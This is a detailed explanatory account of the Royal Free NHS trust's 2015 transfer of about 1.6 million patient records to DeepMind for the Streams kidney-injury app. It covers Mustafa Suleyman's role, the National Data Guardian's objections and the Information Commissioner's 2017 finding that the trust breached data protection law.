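# The Royal Free and DeepMind Patient Data Controversy, and Mustafa Suleyman's Part in It

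## The 2015 agreement and the transfer of 1.6 million patient records

In autumn 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which ran the Royal Free, Barnet and Chase Farm hospitals, began sending identifiable patient records to DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app to warn doctors that a patient's kidneys might be failing. The records belonged to about 1.6 million people, including some who had never had a kidney test, and neither organisation told them. People still argue over the deal because the Royal Free justified it as part of caring for those patients, even though doctors could not yet rely on the app, and because the contract allowed DeepMind to build much more than a kidney alert.

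Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three co-founders, was its head of applied AI, led its health work and signed the contract. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) is the fullest critical account of the deal. Powles is a legal academic, and Hodson is the journalist who revealed the scale of the transfer in *New Scientist* in April 2016. Much of the technical detail comes from Cían Hughes, a doctor who played a central part in developing Streams and gave written evidence for Google and DeepMind when a patient sued them. The High Court judgment, *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (Williams, 2023), sets out his account but mostly leaves the disputed facts open, so his evidence remains untested at trial.

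Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors detect mainly by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. It affects up to 15% of UK hospital admissions, according to *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017), by a team from University College London (UCL), the Royal Free, DeepMind and other institutions. Powles and Hodson link AKI to 40,000 deaths a year, while DeepMind wrote of up to 100,000 in a research application. At the Royal Free, non-specialists often reviewed the day's blood results in a batch, hours after the laboratory had produced them. In June 2014 NHS England told hospitals to install a standard algorithm that would flag likely cases of AKI.

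Hughes had worked on an earlier AKI detection system at UCL. After that project ended in 2015, the Royal Free and UCL went to DeepMind for a replacement. Powles and Hodson write that the clinicians approached DeepMind in July 2015, and note that the company had no experience providing healthcare services.

### Consent and control

A surgeon who hands a patient's notes to a ward nurse does not ask the patient's permission. Staff rely on implied consent, which they assume because patients expect their notes to be shared this way. The National Data Guardian (2018), England's adviser on the confidentiality of health data, described this as a practice that patients appear to accept and that nobody has challenged in court. But NHS guidance allows it only for direct care or local clinical audit. Using identifiable records for another purpose, such as research, requires the patient's explicit consent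 or a special legal approval.

Much therefore depends on what counts as direct care. Dame Fiona Caldicott (2016), then the National Data Guardian, cited her 2013 review, which defined it as activity concerned with preventing, investigating and treating the illness of "an identified individual", including local audit to assure the quality of care. That definition clearly covers a kidney specialist looking up a patient on the ward, but it is much less clear whether it covers a company holding the records of someone who once broke a wrist and never came back. Even DeepMind's panel of independent reviewers, in an email that Caldicott passed on to the Royal Free, found "an unhelpful grey area" where a company stores a patient's data in case the patient returns.

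Under the Data Protection Act 1998, a data controller decided why and how personal data was processed and bore the main legal responsibility for it. A data processor handled the data on the controller's behalf and could act only on the controller's instructions. The Royal Free and DeepMind always described the trust as the controller and DeepMind as its processor.

### What the parties agreed

Suleyman signed the eight-page information sharing agreement for Google UK Limited, and Subir Mondal, the Royal Free's head of information governance, signed for the trust. Williams dates it to "on or about" 29 September 2015, while the trust's medical director, Powis (2016), listed it under 30 September.

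Clause 5 set out the purposes, describing a "proof of concept" platform called Patient Rescue that would provide "Analytics as a Service" to NHS hospital trusts. The platform would produce AKI alerts, which became Streams, and real-time analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". Powles and Hodson read the agreement as letting DeepMind build tools for any illness in any part of the body, with no restriction on using AI on the data. Google and DeepMind answered in court that they pursued only the AKI alerts and processed the records only for Streams. The claimant's barrister could not contradict this, though he noted how little they had disclosed about when and why they dropped the rest. The two accounts can both be true, since a company may do less with data than its contract allows, but patients then depend on the company's restraint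 rather than on the contract.

The agreement covered two forms of data. The first was messages in a standard format called HL7, which the hospitals' computers generated whenever something happened to a patient. The agreement included the messages for admissions, discharges and transfers, test orders, and pathology and radiology results. A message could contain the patient's name, date of birth, address, contact details, sex and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's free-text notes. The second was coded histories of past diagnoses and procedures, which identified each patient only by a number. medConfidential (2016), a group that campaigns on the privacy of medical records, lists the sources of these histories as completed inpatient stays, critical care, and accident and emergency.

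The parties also agreed to include five years of past data, "to aid service evaluation and audit of the new product". In a July 2016 letter to the National Data Guardian, the Royal Free Hospital (2016) gave a different reason, saying that doctors treating AKI look back at old blood tests, earlier kidney injuries and past transplants, and that the app showed them this history for that purpose. Medically, this is a better argument than the one the parties had written down. The trust also said that nobody used the historical data to improve the app or to develop algorithms.

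The remaining terms were more protective. The Royal Free remained the data controller, and DeepMind had to process the data on the Royal Free's instructions and receive it over an encrypted channel. Google UK could anonymise data for research under formal research ethics. For any purpose other than a patient's direct care, the data had to be pseudonymised, with a code replacing the details that identify the person. The project was due to end on 29 September 2017, when DeepMind would return all identifiable data and destroy whatever was left. The parties replaced the agreement early, on 10 November 2016.

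It is unclear how carefully the agreement was drafted. A Royal Free spokesman called it the trust's standard agreement for sharing data with third parties. About six weeks later, the Royal Free Hospital letter instead described it as a document that the trust and DeepMind had drafted together, taking account of the Data Protection Act and the regulator's guidance. medConfidential noticed that the agreement listed only six of the seven Caldicott principles, the NHS's rules for handling confidential information, and suspected that someone had pasted it together from other documents.

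Powles and Hodson also doubted that a contract could make DeepMind a mere processor. They argued that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, because it decided how to store, structure and format the data and applied expertise that the trust lacked. They compared it to a firm that tracks hire cars for a rental company. The rental company sets the overall aim, but the tracking firm uses its own secret methods to decide what to collect and how to analyse it, so the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not treat it as a mere processor. Powles and Hodson saw no written evidence that DeepMind had to act only on instructions, but they seem to be wrong about this, since Williams records such a term. The ICO later investigated the Royal Free as the data controller. In its commentary on that investigation, *ICO investigation into the Royal Free’s use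 of patient data*, the law firm A&O Shearman said it was clear that DeepMind had not received the records for its own purposes.

### The transfer

The Royal Free already had a secure live feed, run by a company called Carelink, that had carried data to UCL for the earlier project. According to Hughes, the trust thought it more efficient to have Carelink redirect the feed to DeepMind than to shut it down and build another. Carelink made the switch in October 2015, and around the same time the trust sent a single large batch of historical records.

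Other sources put the start a month later. Powles and Hodson, relying on the trust's answer to a freedom of information request, say data began flowing on 18 November 2015. The law blog Inside Privacy, summarising the ICO's findings, says processing for safety tests began the same day. DeepMind may have received the data in October and started working on it in November, but this conflicts with the trust's answer, which gives the November date for the data flow itself, and no public document settles the matter.

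Accounts also differ on how many years of records DeepMind received. Powles and Hodson describe more than five years of admissions, going back to 2010. Hughes gave evidence that the trust meant to send five years but sent four at most, because much of the older data was of poor quality or in the wrong format. He said the amount varied by hospital, with up to four years of blood results and radiology reports from the Royal Free Hospital in Hampstead, but only one year of laboratory data from Chase Farm and almost nothing else. Hughes was closer to the data and his account is more specific, so four years is probably the better figure for what DeepMind received, though the parties had agreed on five. Hughes also said that in 2016–17 the trust asked DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014.

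The figure of 1.6 million comes from the ICO's correspondence with the Royal Free. Google and DeepMind did not dispute it in court, though both sides stressed that nobody could yet calculate the exact total. Inside Privacy describes the records as "partial". They also covered people who had never been to one of the trust's hospitals, because the data included results from blood tests that the trust's laboratory ran for local GP clinics.

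Security was never the main complaint about the deal. The data travelled through an encrypted connection over the NHS's secure network to servers in locked cages at a London data centre, where DeepMind rented space and kept the records apart from its other data. Few of its staff had access, and DeepMind logged every access to patient data, according to *Key Q and A for the Media*, a briefing the trust sent to the National Data Guardian in November 2016. medConfidential, a persistent critic of the deal, wrote that nobody had disputed DeepMind's ability to keep the data secure.

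Both sides in the later court case accepted that nobody had asked the patients for consent, told them about the transfer or given them a chance to opt out. Powles and Hodson found that the Royal Free and DeepMind had not consulted the ICO or the health research and medical device regulators about it. DeepMind had completed an NHS self-assessment form on the security of its systems. The project's privacy impact assessment began on 8 October 2015, after the signing, and did not consider the historical records.

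The Royal Free Hospital argued that DeepMind needed everyone's records because a patient might arrive at the hospital and come to avoidable harm if Streams could not show the doctor the relevant history. It added that the existing NHS systems could not have delivered the same benefits. Powles and Hodson replied that by this logic DeepMind could hold the records of every patient in the NHS, since any of them might need Streams one day. They proposed fetching a patient's history only once that patient had the blood test that starts an AKI diagnosis, and thought the trust's systems ought to be able to do this if they could not already. Their proposal would have cut the transfer drastically. Neither side addressed in any detail whether the trust could have built such a system in 2015.

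### How Streams worked

The app itself was fairly simple. Once it was in use at the Royal Free Hospital, from early 2017, an alert went through these steps:

1. The hospital laboratory measured the creatinine in a patient's blood, and the result reached Streams as an HL7 message.
2. Streams ran the result through the NHS algorithm, a fixed decision tree that compares it with the patient's earlier results and grades any injury from stage 1 to stage 3. Hughes confirmed that the tree involves no AI.
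3. If the tree indicated AKI, Streams sent an alert to dedicated iPhones that kidney specialists carried. A critical care nurse also received the more severe ones. The app filtered out dialysis patients, whose creatinine would set off false alarms.
4. The specialist opened the alert and saw the patient's creatinine trend, any earlier AKI, warnings of dangerous complications such as high potassium, and past diagnoses and procedures.
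5. The specialist judged whether the alert mattered and how quickly to go to the bedside. Streams sent another alert if the injury reached a worse stage or had not resolved after 48 hours.

The Royal Free Hospital acknowledged that the decision tree needed only one year of past creatinine results. The app used the rest of the history in the record it showed specialists when they opened an alert, so the case for such a large transfer depends on that part of the app.

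### Testing on real patients

According to Hughes, DeepMind designed and wrote Streams between July and November 2015 using synthetic data, then tested the app in-house on thousands of fictitious patients. Next, it worked with the Royal Free's biochemistry and IT staff to connect Streams to a live feed of made-up records and check that alerts appeared when they should.

Only the last stage of testing involved real patients. Hughes called it clinical safety and effectiveness testing, and it took place at intervals between December 2015 and December 2016. Clinicians identified AKI in their usual way and compared their findings with Streams' results. The Royal Free Hospital gave dates for three rounds: 14–16 December 2015, 6–12 February 2016 and 9–11 May 2016. A trust spokesman said no more than six clinicians took part in each. Hughes estimated that the tests involved 200 to 300 patients, all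 under the kidney team's care. That is less than 0.02% of the people whose records DeepMind held.

The estimate covers only patients whose data someone accessed through the app during the tests. Hughes accepted that all the transferred records were in Streams at the time, after an automated process had rearranged them into a format the app could display. The ICO, which later found the testing unlawful in several respects, counted all 1.6 million.

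Accounts of what the tests were for also conflict. Hughes insisted that they had nothing to do with refining the app's design or functionality, because DeepMind had finished that work on synthetic data. But the Royal Free Hospital had said in a July 2016 letter that the same tests had "a focus on refining the design and functionality of the application". The trust wrote the letter with DeepMind's help, weeks after the third round of tests and years before anyone sued, so the wording is hard to dismiss as a slip. The distinction matters because a final safety check on a finished system is easier to present as part of patient care than work on a prototype.

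DeepMind held the records for more than a year before Streams went live. Hughes said that everyone had expected a quicker launch. The claimant did not accept that this justified sending the data so early.

### The wider plans

On 27 October 2015, Google and DeepMind asked an NHS research ethics committee to approve a study using machine learning to predict AKI "and general patient deterioration". They wrote that the national algorithm could miss cases, misjudge their severity and raise false alarms, and that they thought they could do better. They also wrote that DeepMind had already created a system that generated alerts at the Royal Free, although according to Hughes the app was still in development. The committee approved the study on 10 November, eight days before the ICO says processing began.

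In court, Google and DeepMind said that this approval belonged to the wider Patient Rescue project, which they never pursued, and pointed out that they had promised to anonymise or pseudonymise any patient data first. Earlier evidence partly supports them. Ethics approval was only one of the permissions the study needed, and in a July 2016 letter the Royal Free Hospital said it was still waiting for others and that no work had started. But the letter also described general patient deterioration as one of "our research goals", so the trust had not given up the idea by then.

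The memorandum of understanding that DeepMind and the Royal Free signed on 28 January 2016 shows their ambition even more clearly. It was to last five years and was not legally binding. The parties wanted a "strategic partnership", with the trust as a key development site for DeepMind's future projects. Powles and Hodson list the ideas under discussion: predicting death and readmission in real time, managing beds and junior doctors, and reading traces of babies' heartbeats during labour. Each project would need its own agreement. The trust hoped for "reputational gain". Business Insider's *Google hopes to apply machine learning to NHS data within 5 years* reported that DeepMind hoped for "data for machine learning research", subject to regulatory conditions.

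The Royal Free's board had discussed the memorandum at a confidential meeting that January. DeepMind announced Streams on 24 February 2016 as an app for kidney injury, without mentioning the volume or kind of records the company held. *New Scientist* obtained the memorandum through a freedom of information request, and it became public in June. In July, Suleyman described much the same ambition at a health conference in London, saying that after AKI there was a "real opportunity for us to go much much further".

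## The 2016 disclosure and the National Data Guardian's objections

DeepMind announced its health work on 24 February 2016, after holding the Royal Free's records for at least three months. DeepMind (2016) promised to build what nurses, doctors and patients needed while "absolutely protecting the confidentiality of patient data". Its first two projects were AKI detection and Hark, a newly acquired app for managing clinical tasks. The Next Web reported in *Google's first DeepMind AI health project is missing something* (2016) that, according to the company, neither project had used machine learning so far.

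DeepMind did not tell the public how many patients' records it held, or that the records identified them. When medConfidential put together a timeline that June, it found no evidence that anyone had publicly mentioned the historical data in February.

Hal Hodson revealed the scale of the data sharing on 29 April 2016 in a *New Scientist* report, *Revealed: Google AI has access to huge haul of NHS patient data*. He had obtained the information sharing agreement, which covered every patient at the trust's hospitals. The records included details of HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions, according to the University of Cambridge. ITPro's *Google's DeepMind can read 1.6 million NHS patients' records* noted that it was not yet clear whether patients could opt out.

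### The defence

The first official answers were poor. According to KirCCS, a cyber security research centre at the University of Kent, the Royal Free said that DeepMind would receive no identifiable data and then had to correct itself. On 2 May a Google spokesperson told MedCity News (2016) that DeepMind had made "all this public" two months earlier, and that Patient Rescue was just an old name for Streams. But DeepMind had not made public the scale of the data, which was what people were upset about. The claim about the name is hard to reconcile with Google and DeepMind's later position in court, where they described Patient Rescue as a wider project that they had never pursued.

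From then on, Google insisted that it was working only on kidney injury and would not use the full scope of the contract. The Royal Free said the same in a statement on 4 May. Google also argued that it needed every patient's data because the hospitals did not keep kidney patients' records separate.

DeepMind also gave a medical reason in The Guardian's *DeepMind has best privacy infrastructure for handling NHS data, says co-founder* (2016). It said that kidney injury is more common and more serious in people with several other illnesses, and that a patient whose creatinine has been high for five years needs different treatment from one with a sudden spike.

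DeepMind also promised that the data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Powles and Hodson had no reason to doubt its sincerity, but they thought the promise had little or no legal basis in the contract. News reports at the time, however, said the agreement stopped Google from using the data elsewhere in its business. The High Court later recorded a term confining DeepMind to the trust's instructions, which would have had much the same effect as long as the trust held to that term.

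A Royal Free spokesperson called the arrangement "the same as the other 1,500 agreements" with outside organisations that process NHS patient data. A patient quoted the remark in a letter of complaint, published on eve.gd as *On neural networks and health data privacy* (2016). Powles and Hodson report that some 1,500 outside bodies had completed the NHS's security self-assessment, so the spokesperson may have mistaken a count of security forms for a count of similar contracts. In May the trust also pointed out that patients could opt out, but this did little for people whose records DeepMind had held since the previous autumn.

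### What Suleyman said in 2016

Suleyman defended the deal in the same newspaper interview, published on 6 May. "As Googlers, we have the very best privacy and secure infrastructure", he said, calling DeepMind "such a core part of Google". This was unlikely to reassure people who were worried about Google. He also said that DeepMind had scored 100% on the NHS self-assessment and held the highest certification. The Guardian later corrected this, explaining that the NHS body responsible had certified DeepMind at level two, the highest level it recognised, and that DeepMind had awarded itself level three. The paper also removed a statement that this body approves data-sharing agreements. The body only checked security and had no say in whether DeepMind should have the records.

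Over the summer Suleyman talked about much larger plans. On 5 July, at a congress run by the health think tank the King's Fund, he described "a single, back-end canonical record" that would index every patient and give them some control over it. Hospitals typically spread their data over a hundred or more databases in different formats. Suleyman wanted to combine this data using FHIR, an open standard for exchanging health records, so that other developers could build on it. He said this was "not a research problem" and that DeepMind had already made some progress with the Royal Free on how to do it.

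At an NHS conference in Manchester on 7 September, Suleyman set out a vision of a "truly digital NHS", in which research would cover whole populations and small companies would supply specialist apps. Ten days later, at FutureFest, a festival run by the innovation charity Nesta, he said that DeepMind had launched a business in February to look at how its technology could "radically transform the NHS" and help "better organize and run" it.

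Powles and Hodson thought these speeches confirmed what Google and DeepMind had been denying, that the Royal Free project was about much more than kidneys. DeepMind's reply, printed in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018), was that it had never hidden its wider interests. It had talked about patient deterioration in general at the launch, and Suleyman had told a newspaper that day that he hoped to add alerts for sepsis and that the lack of AI "may change in the future".

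DeepMind is right about the launch, and a speech about a future platform is not evidence that anyone used the 1.6 million records to build it. But Suleyman's July remark about the Royal Free described thinking that had already begun while both organisations were telling the public that the transfer was solely for AKI. That account may well have been accurate about what DeepMind did with the data, but it was a poor explanation of why DeepMind wanted to work with the trust.

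Suleyman conceded something to the critics, telling BBC News that he could "completely understand why there was surprise" and that DeepMind had learned a lot, as IAPP reported in *Google's DeepMind aiming to fix National Health Service data issues*. He was less conciliatory with *Wired* late in the year. ITPro's *DeepMind's co-founder says access to NHS data is essential* (2016) quotes him calling the arrangement "entirely standard and entirely conventional", and saying that the hospital could use patients' information only to improve their direct care.

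In the same interview he had to explain why DeepMind had tested Streams without first approaching the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. He said approval was unnecessary because "we were really only in testing and development". That answer risked undermining the trust's legal case, which depended on Streams providing direct care, because it is hard to see how Streams could have been doing so if it was only being tested and developed.

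### Powles and Hodson's case, and the reply

Powles and Hodson published their paper on 16 March 2017. Hodson had broken the story himself, so the paper is a critic's account, though it relies heavily on documents and responses to freedom of information requests.

Their central argument starts from the Royal Free's own statement that AKI affects more than one in six in-patients. If DeepMind used the data only for AKI, as many as five sixths of the patients had no direct care relationship with it. Implied consent could not cover those patients, so the trust would have needed their explicit consent or special approval through the Confidentiality Advisory Group.

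Powles and Hodson admitted that the fraction of patients with AKI was very unclear. Their figure was for in-patients, while the records also covered people who had only had a blood test at their GP, so the true share was probably lower. However, Streams checks everyone who has a creatinine test, including the many who turn out not to have AKI. Powles and Hodson have a better argument that doesn't depend on the fraction. The records included people who had never had the blood test, had left the hospitals' care or had died, and DeepMind could hardly have been treating them for AKI.

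They added the two arguments described earlier, that DeepMind looked like a joint controller and that it could have limited the histories it fetched to patients who had the relevant test. They also showed that it was practical to tell patients. In 2015 Connecting Care, a project that linked patient records around Bristol, wrote to everyone in the area to explain who would share their data and how to opt out.

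In their paper, Powles and Hodson raised concerns about competition as well as privacy. They feared that early access to NHS data would give DeepMind a lead that smaller companies could not close, and suggested that the NHS ask for a stake in the resulting products, or for free or discounted use of them.

The trust and DeepMind disputed the findings at once. Their joint spokesman told the University of Cambridge that every trust in the country used IT systems to show clinicians current and past records under the same rules. On 15 May six of DeepMind's staff and advisers, led by the surgeon Dominic King and including Cían Hughes, sent the journal a letter in which they alleged 37 factual errors and unsupported statements and complained that only 28 of the paper's 102 references were academic. The editor, Kun, stood by the decision to publish. In April 2018 he printed the letter alongside a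 reply by Powles and Hodson, *Response to DeepMind*, in which they called themselves "technology optimists" who shared the goal of saving lives.

Many of the 37 points are quibbles, but three matter:

- **Storage.** No hospital can predict who will come back, so every records system stores data that nobody may ever look at. A GP surgery does the same when it keeps all its patients' notes on a contractor's software.
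- **Relevance.** Powles and Hodson had used broken bones as an example of irrelevant history. DeepMind replied that a quarter of elderly patients with a hip fracture develop AKI.
- **Direct care.** The relationship exists between a patient and a clinician, so it makes no sense to ask whether a data processor has one.

The last point seriously weakens the one-in-six argument. If DeepMind was only a processor, the question is whether the Royal Free's own clinicians were using the data to care for these patients. They were from early 2017, so the comparison with a GP's software is fair from then on, but it fails for the period of more than a year before that, when Streams was not in routine use.

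### The National Data Guardian's letters

Dame Fiona Caldicott had been working on this question privately since the previous spring. She first wrote to the trust on 12 May 2016, in a letter headed *Google DeepMind* (2016), and her advisory panel met staff from both organisations on 26 May. She then sent the trust a list of questions.

DeepMind's independent reviewers were asking much the same thing. DeepMind had announced this panel of nine public figures, including *Lancet* editor Richard Horton, at the February launch, and it first met in June. Suleyman stressed that the reviewers were unpaid and free to speak publicly. Powles and Hodson doubted that people DeepMind had picked would ever denounce the deal, and noted that by the end of January 2017 the panel had published nothing and voiced no concerns.

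The reviewers had been more useful in private. On 6 July 2016 one of them, Julian Huppert, emailed Caldicott on the panel's behalf. The reviewers had found the definition of direct care too unclear to apply to Streams, and they asked for her view on this "crucial point". They also suggested a third category between direct and indirect care, with stronger safeguards such as access logs and notices to patients.

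Caldicott replied on 29 July that her latest review had heard no evidence that the definition needed changing, and that she had not finished looking at Streams. On 26 August she sent the exchange to the trust, copying in Suleyman, in a letter headed *Request for information* (2016). So by that summer Suleyman knew that DeepMind's own reviewers could not say whether the legal basis was sound.

Her panel reached its conclusions in September. On 12 October she set them out for the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, in the National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital’s sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), and the National Data Guardian sent the MHRA a nearly identical letter the same day. She listed these concerns:

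- The trust relied on implied consent for direct care, but clinicians had not yet used Streams to provide any.
- It had not done enough to tell patients about the sharing or let them object.
- It described the contract as one between a controller and a processor, but parts of it read like an agreement between two controllers, and it lacked some necessary controls.
- It had shared GP blood test results, which the published contract did not cover and for which the GPs were the controllers.
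- It should have assessed the privacy risks at the start.
- Streams was a medical device, and the trust should not deploy it until DeepMind had met the MHRA's requirements.

Caldicott wanted the Royal Free to resolve all this before going any further. She also planned to suggest that it consider taking the data back from DeepMind, since nobody was using the app, and suspend the monthly updates. She could only make suggestions, not give formal advice, because her post had no basis in statute yet. She was consulting the regulators before making these suggestions to avoid prejudicing their work.

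### The replacement agreement

The Royal Free did not take the data back. On 10 November it signed a new five-year deal with DeepMind, possibly without having seen Caldicott's list.

The trust signed the new contracts directly with DeepMind, whereas the 2015 agreement had been with Google UK. One contract set out the services and another governed data processing. In *Request for Information* (2016), a letter to Caldicott, Royal Free London said the new terms defined DeepMind's work more precisely and strengthened its commitments on security and privacy. DeepMind published the contracts with few redactions. A year after the transfer, the trust also put up posters and prepared leaflets explaining how it used patients' data.

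Suleyman (2016) announced the deal on 22 November in *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology*. He said that Streams had completed its MHRA registration and would reach the wards early in 2017. DeepMind would then extend it to sepsis and other causes of organ failure, and add messaging and task management. He also said that the trust and the independent reviewers could examine a log of every access to the data, and that DeepMind was building a system to let the trust continuously check who had looked at what and why. Other developers would be able to build on the same infrastructure, perhaps including "the first AI-enabled tools".

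medConfidential (2018) was unimpressed, because the data that DeepMind processed stayed the same. The privacy assessment that the trust sent to Caldicott carries the date 17 November, a week after the signing, although earlier drafts may have existed. The new contracts did deal with much of the secrecy and vagueness of the old one. They could not supply a legal basis for the year that had already passed.

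### Why testing was not direct care

Caldicott gave the trust her view on 16 December in the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), again copying in Suleyman. Developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", she wrote, even if the finished product will provide it. Implied consent also depends on what patients would reasonably expect, and she did not believe they would have expected this. At Denham's request, she agreed that the ICO would take the lead.

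The trust's medical director replied to the National Data Guardian on 22 December that she had misunderstood (Powis, 2016). He said the trust had used patient data only to test Streams before deployment, never to develop it, and asked for a meeting before she said anything publicly. But the trust itself had given her the impression that the work was development, by telling her in July that the tests focused on refining the app's design and functionality.

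The distinction did not change her mind. She wrote to Powis again on 20 February 2017, and Sky News published the leaked letter on 15 May, the day DeepMind's staff wrote to the journal. According to Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Access to U.K. Health Data Deemed 'Inappropriate'*, she reasoned that the tests were mainly meant to check that the app worked, not to improve the patients' outcomes. Direct care has to serve the identified person whose records are used, but a test mainly benefits people who come to the hospital after the app goes live.

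However, one statement suggests that the testing did give some patients direct care. At the February 2016 launch, Chris Laing, the Royal Free kidney specialist who helped design Streams, said that in two pilots he had intervened earlier and improved the care of over half the patients it identified (Digital Health, *Google’s AI outfit focuses on health tech*). This is difficult to reconcile with Hughes's later account, in which clinicians found AKI in their usual way and then compared results. Even if Laing was right, that care could justify using the records of a few hundred people at most.

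Some clinicians thought Caldicott's position was impractical. Mark Wardle, a neurologist who had founded a health records company, wrote on his blog that the final stages of testing needed real patient information to make a system safe. The Royal Free said that hospitals did this routinely and that no responsible one would deploy an untested system, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017). Such tests may be necessary, but that does not make implied consent the correct basis for them. Caldicott accepted that organisations needed clearer guidance and asked the Department of Health to look at it.

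Healthwatch Camden's *Royal Free London/DeepMind media coverage 16th May 2017* (2017) passed on a message in which the trust stressed that Caldicott had found no problem with the live app or the November contracts. This was true, but her letters to the trust had dealt with the original transfer and the testing, and she had not endorsed the new contracts either. DeepMind was more contrite, saying on its website that it should have publicised its plans before starting work with the Royal Free and done more to tell patients how it would process their data. Caldicott's opinion was still not binding, but the ICO, which could fine the trust, said that its own investigation was close to finishing.

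## The Information Commissioner's 2017 ruling and DeepMind's response

The ICO announced on 3 July 2017, after a year-long investigation, that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act 1998 by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams. In the ICO's press release, *Royal Free* (2017), Elizabeth Denham said that patients would not reasonably have expected this and that the trust "could and should have been far more transparent". Her decision concerned the clinical safety testing that began in November 2015, not the live app.

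### The four breaches

The Act contained eight data protection principles. According to Williams, the ICO found that the trust had failed to comply with four of them.

Principle One required organisations to process personal data fairly and lawfully. The Royal Free had relied on implied consent for direct care, but the ICO agreed with Caldicott that testing an app was not direct care. The trust therefore had neither consent nor any other way to satisfy its duty of confidence to patients. Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* repeats the ICO's example of someone who had visited the hospital's accident and emergency department in the past five years and would not have expected a third party to have their data to test a new phone app.

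Under Principle Three, personal data had to be adequate, relevant and not excessive. The trust had not shown that it needed 1.6 million records to test Streams, or that using so many was proportionate.

Principle Six protected people's rights over their data, including a right under section 10 of the Act to stop an organisation processing it. The trust had told patients too little for them to use that right.

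Digital Health noted that Principle Seven, usually thought of as the security principle, also required proper contractual controls over a data processor. The 2015 agreement did not do enough to keep the data to the minimum or limit what DeepMind could use it for. The ICO was also concerned that the trust had not assessed the privacy risks before the project started.

The ICO did not ban testing with real patient records, though some clinicians had feared it would. Hogan Lovells' *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR’s Lens* pointed out that the ICO had left the question open and wanted the trust to address it in a privacy impact assessment.

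### Why the Royal Free, and why no fine

The ICO ruled against the Royal Free because the Act made the data controller responsible for following the principles. In her letter to the trust, quoted by A&O Shearman, Denham accepted that the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind its processor. On this point the ICO sided with DeepMind rather than with Powles and Hodson, who had written that the company was arguably a joint controller.

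A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement "a red herring", because most of the failings would have been the same if the trust had built and tested the app itself. This is right about the missing legal basis but less convincing about the other failings, since the ICO's own example depended on a third party having the data, and the breach of Principle Seven concerned a contract with an outside company.

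The ICO could fine a data controller up to £500,000, but not a processor. Three weeks before the ruling, medConfidential's *Google DeepMind and the Royal Free* (2017) had argued that DeepMind did not deserve the usual discount on a penalty, but the ICO accepted that DeepMind was only a processor and so could not fine it. To fine the trust, the ICO would have had to show that the breach was likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and A&O Shearman doubted that it could have.

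Instead, the ICO asked the Royal Free to sign an undertaking, a formal promise that does not rest on any statutory power. The trust had to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials;
- set out how it would meet its duty of confidence in any future trial that used personal data;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps to keep patients informed;
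- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the Commissioner, who could publish them.

SCL's *ICO Ruling on Royal Free and Google DeepMind Trial* (2017) said that cynics might see little in the ruling beyond duties the trust already had, and might conclude that a health trust which breaks the law with good intentions "will suffer no real penalty". That view had some merit, although the audit was a new burden.

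The trust kept running the Streams app while it made the changes, as the undertaking allowed. By then, clinicians were using it to treat patients.

### DeepMind's admission

DeepMind replied the same day in a post that Suleyman signed with Dominic King, the surgeon who had led the company's letter against Powles and Hodson. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the NHS, the rules on patient data and people's fears about a big technology company working in health. They wrote that DeepMind had thought of its work as technology for clinicians when it should also have been accountable to patients and the public, and added, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

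They also conceded that the 2015 agreement could have been much more detailed, that keeping quiet about the work that year was a mistake, and that DeepMind had not done enough to tell patients or let them challenge its priorities. This was a real change from late 2016, when Suleyman defended the arrangement as entirely standard.

But they did not apologise or concede that DeepMind had broken the law, and they stressed that the findings were about the Royal Free. They wrote that the ICO "wasn't satisfied" that the testing had a legal basis, without saying whether they agreed. They did not mention the finding that the trust had failed to justify the number of records, the criticism most likely to affect the records DeepMind still held.

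They said DeepMind had appointed its independent reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", which was generous to the company. DeepMind already had the records when it announced the panel, only about two months before the *New Scientist* report.

The Royal Free signed the undertaking. Its group chief medical officer, Chris Streather, said a year later that the trust had accepted the findings and taken steps to deal with them (Royal Free London).

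The independent reviewers published their first annual report two days after the ruling. They called for a way to test systems effectively without compromising confidential data. medConfidential replied that such methods already existed, including a test environment for the Royal Free's records system, and that DeepMind had not used them. It thought the reviewers had avoided the obvious questions about how DeepMind got the data.

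### Did the data keep flowing unlawfully?

medConfidential had a more serious complaint, which was that DeepMind was still receiving the data. In its June 2017 letter to the National Data Guardian, it accepted that some patients whose records appeared in Streams might well be getting direct care. Its objection concerned people who had never had a blood test at the hospital or would never return. It also complained that the page listing which data DeepMind would receive was missing from the published copy of the November 2016 contract, and that DeepMind had promised to restore the page but had not done so.

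After the ruling, medConfidential said DeepMind was still receiving excessive data in breach of all four principles. This claim went further than the ICO's ruling, which covered only the testing. medConfidential also said it had no major concerns about DeepMind's work with three other London trusts, and had seen no evidence that the company was hiding deliberate wrongdoing rather than embarrassment.

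ICO staff privately had a similar worry about the live app. In October 2017 Victoria Cetinkaya, a senior policy officer, emailed the National Data Guardian's office to ask whether implied consent could cover it. She pointed out that most of the million-plus people in Streams would never have a decision about their own care made using it, because that would happen only if they came back to the hospital and had a test. Emails later released by the National Data Guardian show that that office gave informal guidance by phone ten days later, but they don't include the guidance itself.

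In February 2019, Cetinkaya was still asking what proportionality required when an organisation screens a whole population's records to find the few people who need care. The Guardian's office answered that the organisation should assess whether using so much data was necessary and proportionate, and whether it could leave out patients with a minimal chance of being selected. This was close to what Powles and Hodson had been asking for since 2017.

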